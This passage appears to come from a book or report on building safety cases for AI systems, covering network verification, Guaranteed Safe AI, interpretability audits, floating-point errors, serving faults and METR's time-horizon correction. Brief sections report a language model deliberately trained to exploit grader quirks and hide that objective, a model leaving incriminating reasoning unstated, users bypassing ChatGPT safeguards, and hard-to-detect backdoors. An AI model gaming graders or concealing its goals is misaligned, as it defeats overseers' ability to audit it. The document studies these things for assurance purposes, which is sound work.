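Engineers can also try to verify the network itself. The property that researchers study most is local robustness, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define for an image x that the network f correctly labels c:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = c

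The proof shows that every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. Researchers often measure this distance by the largest change to any one pixel value. With ε = 1/255, each value in an ordinary digital image can go up or down by one step, which a person would not notice. The proof covers all combinations of such changes, far more than anyone could test. It doesn't cover a photograph of the same object from another angle, because that usually changes many pixels by much more than ε.

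Most verifiers calculate a range for each number in the network, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂

Each y lies between −2 and 2, so adding the ranges puts z between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, so z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. Suppose safety requires z to stay below 3. Adding the ranges can't confirm this and returns "unknown", while a method that tracks how y₁ and y₂ depend on the inputs proves it. Both methods are sound, since neither would ever report a false property as proved.

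When even the better ranges are too wide, the verifier splits the problem into cases. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If the ranges don't show whether a unit's input will be positive or negative, the verifier checks both cases separately. Thirty such undecided units can produce about a billion combinations, and a large network may have many thousands of these units. Good verifiers rule out most combinations early, but no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

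### How large a network can anyone verify?

Verification researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks on the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found an input that broke it in the other 1,182. These are some of the networks that the organisers set, though the tools did not solve every task:

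| Network | Parameters | What the tools tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a small region around a sentence gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to turn obeys set rules over ranges of five flight measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
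| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one pixel, several or all of them change |

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16 and over two million times as many as the vision transformers, which are the closest in design to a language model. The team that supplied those transformers deliberately made them shallow and narrow so that the tools might be able to analyze them.

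A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. Kaulen used the winning tool on six image classifiers that he had trained to be provably robust, and allowed it 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks. It ran out of time on 5% of the checks, and on 14% for one network. Such training also reduces accuracy. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57% of the test images correctly, and the tool could prove for only 35% that such changes would leave the correct label in place.

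A timeout doesn't mean that the network is unsafe. One set of tasks in the competition uses networks that a program has rewritten to be harder to verify without changing their outputs. The organisers also recorded wrong or unsupported answers from the tools, including one from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place. Even a correct proof may apply to a network whose arithmetic differs slightly from that of the one in use.

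More computing power will help somewhat. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the calculation over two graphics processors and computed ranges for an artificial network with about a billion parameters, but this only tested memory use on a network with a single hidden layer and did not establish any useful property. For language models, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is more realistic than competing work. It examines GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and tries to certify its prediction of the next word when the numbers that represent the input shift very slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. A smaller safety margin had certified 54%, but the researchers widened it until random and adversarial checks found no more false certificates. The result is therefore good experimental evidence but not a mathematical proof.

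A larger obstacle for the retailer is stating the property it needs to prove. The sentence classifier in the table shows how far existing properties are from that one. Its designers took a sentence, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and used a separate language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers. They treated each list as a point, drew the smallest box that contained all the points, and used the tools to try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Such a proof doesn't cover wordings that fall outside the box, and a fraudster may choose one. It also doesn't cover the separate language model, which is much larger than the classifier and determines where each wording falls. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of bigger AI models. The retailer might find one useful for that, but would still need tests to learn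 how many frauds the filter stops.

Proving something about every possible message is harder still. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier with access only to inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, try every possible input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and word fragments), so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of just 20 tokens. A verifier that uses the network's structure may avoid much of this work, and they propose translating language models into simpler machines with a limited number of states. But their translation covers a network with one layer, and it requires a table of the network's outputs for all texts up to a chosen length, which grows exponentially with that length.

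### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to build AI systems that they can prove are safe, or for which they can at least calculate a reliable upper limit on the risk. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model and produces a certificate that others can audit. If a full proof isn't feasible, the verifier can instead provide a sound upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computation.

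For the refund agent, the world model would describe orders, deliveries, customers and accounts, and how each of the agent's tools changes them. The specification might require that at most 1 in 100,000 sessions ends with a payment to somebody who isn't entitled to it. Any guarantee would depend on the world model being accurate. If it leaves out the possibility of forged delivery records, even a correct proof may offer no protection against them. The specification must also capture what the retailer means by "entitled". Finally, the system in use must be the one covered by the proof, and the retailer would struggle to confirm this if it accesses the AI model over the internet.

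No world model is exact, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a conservative one, which allows for everything that could really happen even if it also allows for things that couldn't. The proof about the payment code already does this, since it holds whatever the customer writes and whatever the AI model decides. The approach is less helpful with entitlement, because if the world model allows any delivery record to be false, only an agent that never pays anyone can be proved never to pay the wrong person. To get a useful result, the retailer needs an upper limit on how often records are false, and it can learn that limit only from experience. The proof then relies on an empirical estimate, with all its uncertainty.

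Analyzing a system's design is still worth attempting because tests alone have a poor record against determined people. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good reason to try to develop a theory of how networks behave, but a weaker reason to expect guarantees soon, since bridge engineers could measure how steel responds to a load and rely on it to respond the same way next time.

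### What the British programme has delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set up the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the idea. ARIA first described the aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper was to come with quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA set out a plan to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine learning this required, and sought applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

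ARIA has since changed the plan. Its updated *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* says that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that ARIA had moved the £18 million elsewhere. ARIA put more effort into the tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, which it intends to make open infrastructure. It expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers designed most of what the world model has to describe.

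The main product of ARIA's programme so far appears to be a toolkit still in development. ARIA wrote that success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain, and the toolkit does not yet demonstrate this. Dalrymple has also become more pessimistic about the timing. Mint's *'We will be outcompeted'* quotes him as saying that the science needed to make advanced AI systems reliable "is just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". The next best thing, he says, is to control and limit the damage.

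### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

Critics of the proposal argued in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules connecting those symbols to physics, chemistry and biology. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful to people, for example, would require the world model to predict what a new virus does inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell.

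The critics add that even complete rules would not be enough, because a prediction also needs data on the starting conditions, and nobody can measure the state of a whole body in enough detail. They point out that existing proofs about machines establish much less. For example, engineers formally checked the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land.

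Physicists may well already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday events, but that doesn't answer the objection, because nobody can calculate the course of an infection from the laws of particle physics. Practical predictions use simplified, higher-level descriptions, and the gaps are in those descriptions.

A better reply to the critics is that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify and choose narrower claims to prove. They might prove that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens, or that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials. But this reply gives up the broad claim. The proof about the synthesiser doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list, and somebody still has to check that the physical machine matches its design.

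Conservative world models resolve part of the objection about starting conditions. The payment code needs no data about the customer because the limit holds even in the worst case, just as a bridge designer doesn't need to know the weight of each lorry if there is a reliable maximum. The approach fails when the worst case is unacceptable and engineers can't rule it out, as with the new virus and, on a smaller scale, the false delivery record.

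Run-time checks rely least on predicting what a system will do. The operator lets an untrusted AI system propose each action together with a proof that the action obeys the rules, and a small trusted program checks the proof before anything happens. Checking a proof is usually easy, even when finding one is hard. The retailer could require the refund agent to supply an order number, a delivery record and the identity of the logged-in customer, and the checker would reject any payment for which these don't match. The retailer then doesn't need to know how the AI model reaches its decisions, but it does need accurate records and a safe fallback for when the check fails. A fallback is easier to provide for a refund, which can be held until a member of staff reviews it, than for a car at motorway speed, which has to respond immediately.

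These replies succeed for limits on what software may do with its tools, money and data, and much of the retailer's case could rest on such limits. The objections still hold for outcomes that depend on people or living things. The claim of 1 bad session in 100,000 depends partly on such outcomes, so although the retailer can prove that a stranger never sees another customer's account, it has to estimate how often people deceive its agent.

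### Equal test scores, unequal behaviour

Knowing a network's design, training data and test score isn't always enough to predict how it will behave. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same design on the same data, varying only the random seed, which determines such things as the network's starting values. The classifiers' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test images but varied much more on others, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found similar differences in medical networks that read images of skin and eyes.

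Many networks can fit the training data equally well yet behave differently in use, and chance partly determines which one training produces. D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests that imitated the conditions of use, so they did not measure how often these differences cause harm in practice. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should record development decisions from the start. Given the stress-test results, even a complete and correct record can apply equally to two networks that behave differently.

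In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues tested many networks on familiar and unfamiliar data and found that a network's accuracy on one was usually a good predictor of its accuracy on the other. The relationship was weaker in some cases, including images of tissue from different hospitals. A better test score is therefore usually a good sign of better performance in a new setting, but a developer can't assume it.

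Two traffic-sign classifiers from the verification competition ranked differently on German and Chinese signs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first recognised 96.5% of German signs and the second 95.3%, but on Chinese signs the first scored 81.5% and the second 83.9%. The networks differed in design as well as training, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of chance. It does show why the retailer should repeat the refund and fraud tests before accepting a supplier's updated AI model, even if the model's overall score is equal or slightly better.

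### Looking inside the network

If a network's design doesn't determine its behaviour, researchers can examine the trained network itself. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the first one's internal activity into a large number of "features". Many features become active for a recognisable subject, such as a place or a type of computer error.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such tools help find a fault that an AI model conceals. The researchers trained a language model to exploit the quirks of the automated graders that score AI models during training. For instance, it learnt to put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, because it had been trained on text stating that graders scored this highly. The researchers then asked four teams who did not know about this objective to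 investigate the model.

Three of the teams discovered the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and experiments with the model's behaviour. With an autoencoder, an investigator can see which features are active while the model writes an innocent-looking answer, then look for training texts that activate the same features. Here the search led to documents about the graders' quirks. The fourth team could only converse with the model, without access to its internals or training data, and did not find the objective.

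Evidence from a model's internals doesn't depend on what the model writes, which is valuable when a model such as Astra can leave incriminating information out of its visible reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how much the internals contributed by themselves, because all three successful teams also had the training data. But researchers can test a suspicious feature by strengthening or suppressing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

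Failing to find a suspicious feature is much weaker evidence than finding one. As with a clean safety test, the value of a clean inspection depends on how often the inspectors would catch a real fault. Four teams and one planted fault are far too few to establish that rate, and the teams could find documents describing the fault in the training data. Autoencoders also capture only part of a network's activity, and nobody can interpret all the features they produce. A dangerous tendency may be spread across several features that look harmless separately.

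Some faults may also produce no visible activity until a particular input triggers them. An inspector who never gives the refund agent a case involving both store credit and a cancelled order won't see how it handles that combination. In the extreme case, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, somebody could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

The retailer bought its AI model and, like the fourth team, sees only the answers. It can ask the supplier whether anyone has inspected the model's internals. A report that the inspectors found nothing will be stronger evidence if it also states what share of planted faults the same inspectors found in a test, using faults of the kind that would matter for refunds.

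## Where do calculation errors enter?

A safety case depends on computer arithmetic in at least three places: the verifier that proves properties of a network, the servers that run the AI model, and the scripts that turn test results into a failure rate. An error in any of them can lead to a false conclusion, even if the engineers chose a sensible method and reported their results honestly.

### Rounding and the order of addition

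Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, much as scientific notation does. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits. It can store 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. The next whole number needs 25 binary digits, so the computer rounds it back to 16,777,216. In single precision, therefore,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

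Double precision, which uses 64 bits, keeps 53 binary digits and gives the correct answer, 1. It makes the same mistake with 2⁵³.

The order of the additions also matters. If the computer subtracts first, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 comes to 1 even in single precision. A network calculates long sums at every layer. To save time, a graphics processor splits each sum among many units that work in parallel, then combines their partial totals. How it splits the sum depends on the hardware, the software libraries and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). The same message may therefore go through slightly different arithmetic when the system is busy than when it is quiet.

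These differences are usually tiny, but a proof can depend on them. Suppose the retailer limits total refunds to £200,000 a month and stores the running total in pence as a single-precision number. The code adds each refund to the total and rejects any that would take it over the limit. Engineers use ordinary algebra, which assumes exact numbers, to prove that the total never exceeds the limit. But once the stored total reaches £167,772.16, the code rounds away any added penny, so the agent could issue 1p refunds indefinitely without reaching the limit.

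### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Rounding errors can also invalidate a verifier's guarantee about a neural network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) studied small image classifiers that a verifier had certified as locally robust. They found images within the certified distance of an original that the networks labelled differently from it. They did this without altering the networks, by looking for cases where the verifier had only just been able to certify the network, so that a rounding error was enough to change the label. They also compared five ways of running the same network on ordinary and graphics processors. The rounding errors differed, so an attacker would have to search for misclassified images separately for each.

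Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this is not enough to make them sound for a deployed network. The output limits they calculate hold for the ideal network, which uses exact numbers. The retailer's customers use the deployed network, which rounds at every step and may produce outputs outside those limits.

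A careful verifier calculates a range after each step and rounds its ends outwards. If it calculates the sum above in single precision in the order 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the range runs from 2²⁴ to 2²⁴ + 2 after the first step and from 0 to 2 after the second. This covers both the exact answer, 1, and the computer's answer, 0. If the verifier uses the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 instead, nothing needs rounding and the range contains only the exact answer, 1. But a computer that adds in the first order will output 0, which is outside that range.

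Szász and colleagues show that this kind of interval analysis always covers the exact answer. It also covers the deployed network's answer if the verifier uses the same number format and adds in the same order as the computer. But if the computer may add in any order, a verifier that follows only one order will miss a possible result for some sums. More advanced methods, which track how each quantity depends on the inputs, have the same weakness because they do much the same calculation for a plain sum.

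A verifier could cover every case by checking the orders of addition that produce the lowest and highest results, but Szász and colleagues found no easy way to identify those orders. For example, adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result. The researchers suspect the problem is intractable in general, and even ten numbers can be arranged in 3.6 million orders.

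To test whether real verifiers miss behaviour that depends on how a computer runs a network, Szász and colleagues altered a small classifier of handwritten digits to behave this way. They made two mirror-image versions sensitive to numerical precision and three sensitive to the order of addition. One of the precision-sensitive versions labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, with the same parameters and images. They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images.

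| Altered network | Where its accuracy collapsed | Verifier configurations that missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to precision (two versions) | At one of the two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, first version | In 5 of 8 combinations of software, hardware and batch size | 0 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, second version | In 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Reacts to order, third version | In none of the 8 | 10 of 10 |

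Every configuration therefore failed on at least two kinds of network. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the second of the order-sensitive networks to luck, because their proofs show that success there was not guaranteed.

The experiment used one small image classifier, and the researchers built the altered networks to expose the gap, so it doesn't measure how often certificates are wrong for unaltered networks. Jia and Rinard's images show that such errors can occur, but those cases were very close to the limit of what the verifier could certify. The third order-sensitive network did not misbehave in any of the eight combinations. Szász and colleagues still count it against the verifiers, because it is hard to list every order of addition that a complex system might use.

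For an honestly trained network, rounding is probably a smaller worry than choosing the wrong property to prove. Rounding is a greater danger when the buyer doesn't trust the supplier. A retailer that accepts a small fraud filter because it comes with a certificate could receive one that works during verification but fails on the retailer's own servers.

One remedy is to have the deployed network use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, like a ledger kept in whole pence. Additions are then exact as long as the total fits in the available space, so their order doesn't matter, and the error from rounding elsewhere has a known limit. This would also fix the retailer's monthly limit. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic instead would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

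Another remedy is deterministic execution, in which the operator fixes the precision, rounding and order of every operation, and the verifier follows the same steps. The operator may lose some of the speed gained by letting the hardware schedule operations. It would also have to repeat the proof after any change of chip or software library that affected these details. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that does all this, and they expect any practical one to need strong assumptions about the system on which the network runs.

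### From the tested AI model to the served one

Testing avoids the problem of the ideal network because the testers run a real one, with all its rounding. But the results apply to the retailer's customers only if those customers get the same network, run in the same way. Several companies may offer the same AI model on different chips and software, and they may not all run it properly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, explains that METR's staff have to identify a provider with "stable, correct inference" before they test an open-source model. Inference is the running of a trained network.

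Even one provider can give different answers to the same message when a language model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, is set to zero. At that setting, the model always picks the token with the highest computed probability. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer may diverge because each new token depends on the ones before it. In an extreme case of how batch size can matter, one of Szász and colleagues' altered networks labelled 0.11% of images correctly when a graphics processor handled them one at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten together.

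Ordinary networks are not designed to react like that, but the retailer still shouldn't treat one good answer at temperature zero as proof that the agent will always answer that message well, especially if its testers sent messages one at a time to an idle server.

Compression can make a much larger difference than the order of addition, because it changes most of the network's parameters before the calculation starts rather than the last digits of some sums during it. Compression saves memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 16 bits each, the 175 billion parameters of a network the size of GPT-3 take up 350 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up about 88 gigabytes, but 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. If those values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, a parameter of 0.30 becomes 0.33.

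A compressed network may score about as well as the original on an ordinary test but handle rare cases differently, so a short test of the compressed version would not be enough to support the retailer's claim. The safety case needs to record the number format of the model the testers used, and the retailer needs to know if its supplier changes that format. Compression can make proofs easier when it replaces floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, but the verifier then has to examine the compressed network, not the original.

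### Anthropic's serving faults

Providers rarely describe such problems in detail, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults in the company's servers made Claude's answers worse during August and early September 2025. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Their next message was likely to go to the same wrong server, so the bad answers were concentrated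 among the same users.

A second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and others got obvious errors in code.

The third fault came from rounding. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mixture of number formats. Anthropic calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some operations to 32 bits to save time. In the 16-bit format, probabilities of 0.4015 and 0.4020 both round to about 0.4023, so two tokens may be tied in one step while another step correctly ranks one above the other.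 This mismatch could remove the most probable token from consideration.

In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a failure of its own, which is almost exactly what happened here. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

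Anthropic's usual checks did not catch these problems. The company tests new versions on benchmarks and safety evaluations and releases them to a small group first, but it admits that its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token in the middle of a task may not change the final score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the servers customers use.

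Early reports gave little idea of the scale. In *Anthropic status*, the developer Willison (2025) relayed the company's early September statement that the first fault had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a greater impact from 29 August. Anthropic published the 16% figure about a week later. The two statements are compatible because the first covers a month and the 16% figure covers an hour, but anyone judging the risk on 31 August would have needed the hourly figure.

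For the refund agent, even a small fault of this kind could use up most of the allowance. Suppose that 0.8% of sessions, or 8,000 a month, go to badly configured servers, where 1 session in 1,000 fails by ending with an unauthorised payment or disclosure. That would cause 8 failures a month, when the agent is allowed only ten in total. If 16% of sessions went to those servers for a whole month, there would be 160 failures. A test of 3,000 sessions routed in the same way would probably not reveal the smaller fault, because only about 24 sessions would reach the badly configured servers and probably none of those would fail.

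The choice of provider matters too. Customers could also reach Claude through Amazon and Google. The misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon or 0.0004% through Google, and the other two faults did not occur on either. If the retailer had tested Claude through Amazon and then served its customers directly through Anthropic, its test results would have been weak evidence of how Claude performed for those customers that month.

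### METR's correction of March 2026

An AI model can run as intended during a test and still get the wrong score, because evaluators can make mistakes when they turn thousands of passes and failures into a number. One such number is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI model is expected to succeed half the time. A developer might use a time horizon in an inability argument, for example to claim that an AI model cannot carry out an attack that would take an expert a week.

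METR gives each AI model about 230 tasks and fits a curve for the probability p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR aims to choose the h and β that make the observed results most likely. But its code had also been subtracting a penalty equal to β², as METR (2026) explained in a note of 20 March. Statisticians often add such penalties to discourage extreme values, a technique called regularisation. The penalty pulled β towards zero and made every curve flatter than the results justified.

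A flatter fitted curve of success rate against task length can exaggerate a capable AI model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, and there are too few long tasks to show exactly where its success rate drops to 50%. If the curve's slope parameter, β, is 1, the curve reaches 50% at 8 hours. If β is 0.9, it reaches 50% at about 9.3 hours.

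METR corrected the mistake on 3 March by making the penalty so weak that it has no practical effect. The 50% horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest at the time, was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR did not explain how it had found the mistake, but it publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can also check the calculation.

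The mistake could make an inability argument look too strong or too weak, depending on which figure the argument used. For the most capable AI models, the 50% horizon had been too high, so a developer who relied on it would have been too cautious. But the penalty had lowered the 50% horizons of weak AI models and generally lowered the 80% horizons, the task lengths at which a model is expected to succeed four times out of five. A developer who relied on one of those figures would have understated what its AI model could do.

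The correction was small compared with the uncertainty that METR already acknowledged. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its ability. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

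After finding one mistake, METR looked for other parts of the analysis that might affect the results. The table gives some of its alternative figures for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
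| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because the AI model's horizon falls when METR improves its results. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. The distortion comes from the curve's poor fit on very short tasks, not from a mistake in the arithmetic.

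METR also compared its method with others by leaving out groups of tasks and predicting the results on them. A version that gave every AI model the same slope predicted best. Discouraging unusual slopes was therefore reasonable, but the old code pulled slopes towards zero instead of a typical value.

The human times are another weak point. When METR (2026) introduced the current set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In the November reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own alternatives lower them. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler says an AI wrote practically all the code, so this analysis also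 needs checking. If it is right, forecasts based on the trend are more reliable than a claim that an AI model fails at tasks above a particular length.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI models. He estimated the curve's shape from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted results better.

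Other organisations reuse METR's figures, so an error can spread. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its numbers directly from METR's analysis. A safety case that cited both would appear to have two sources in agreement, but any mistake in METR's figures would be in both.

The retailer's own analysis is much simpler, but it can still go wrong. Suppose the script that counts bad sessions skips any transcript it cannot read, and fraudsters use unusual characters that make their transcripts unreadable. The script would then report a clean test because it had left out the sessions that mattered most. The retailer can easily catch some such mistakes by adding 20 invented bad sessions to the log, including a few in strange formats, and checking that the script finds all 20.

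## What if the specification is wrong?

A safety case can fail even when its arithmetic is correct, because the engineers may have checked the system against the wrong rule. Suppose the retailer wants a member of staff to review every large payment before it goes out, so the specification forbids the agent to issue a refund above £100 without approval. A fraudster who has ordered a £990 television could then ask for a £99 partial refund in each of ten sessions, with a new complaint each time. The payment code would allow all ten, because each refund is below the limit and their running total never exceeds the price of the order. The retailer would pay out £990 without any staff review, even though the code met its specification.

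Safety depends on a chain from what people want, to the written specification, to the software, to what happens in the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, describes a similar chain with a substantial difficulty at each gap. A proof covers only the middle link, between the specification and the software. Tests cover a little more because they run the real software, but somebody still has to decide which results count as failures, and that decision is also a specification. If the retailer's testers count a session as bad only when a refund breaks the £100 rule, they will record the television fraud as ten clean sessions.

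A specification error can also defeat several safeguards at once. If the review queue contains only refunds above £100, staff never see the ten refunds of £99, so their catch rate for this fraud is zero instead of the 80% in the retailer's calculation. Better payment code or staff training would not change that.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

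Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with two identical units, one active and one in reserve. Part of their software aligned the instruments before lift-off and calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. It converted this number from 64-bit floating point to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and after about 37 seconds the number exceeded that limit.

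The alignment served no purpose by then. On Ariane 4 it ran for some 40 seconds after lift-off because of a feature that let the launch team resume quickly if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds. The team had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably to avoid changing software that worked.

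The oversized number need not have destroyed the rocket, but the supplier of the units had followed a specification that required each one to shut down its processor after any software error. This requirement was based on the assumption that errors come from random hardware failures, which a reserve unit would not share. The reserve unit was running the same software, so it had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which used it as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

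The engineers had found seven variables that might become too large to convert and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal number on Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody had to check the reasoning against the new rocket, and no test of the units used the new trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight replaced the units with software. According to the board, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault.

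A proof might have helped indirectly. To prove that the conversion never fails, engineers need an upper limit on the horizontal number. A proof using Ariane 4's limit would have succeeded without showing that the conversion was safe on Ariane 5, but reviewers would at least have had a written figure to compare with the new trajectory. The assumptions behind the retailer's £100 limit may also need to be written down and checked against how refunds are handled now. Perhaps the company introduced the limit when a few clerks handled all refunds and would have recognised a customer who came back for the tenth time. An agent that starts every session afresh would not recognise that customer, so the limit would no longer give the same protection.

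### Bugs in software that engineers had proved correct

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for errors that remained in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs in these systems, which keep copies of the same data on several computers and are hard to program correctly.

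| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disks | 11 | Verdi's code expected to receive each request in one piece, and crashed when only part of one arrived |
| Verification tools | 3 | One of IronFleet's tools could report a false program as verified if the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
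| Proved protocols | 0 | – |

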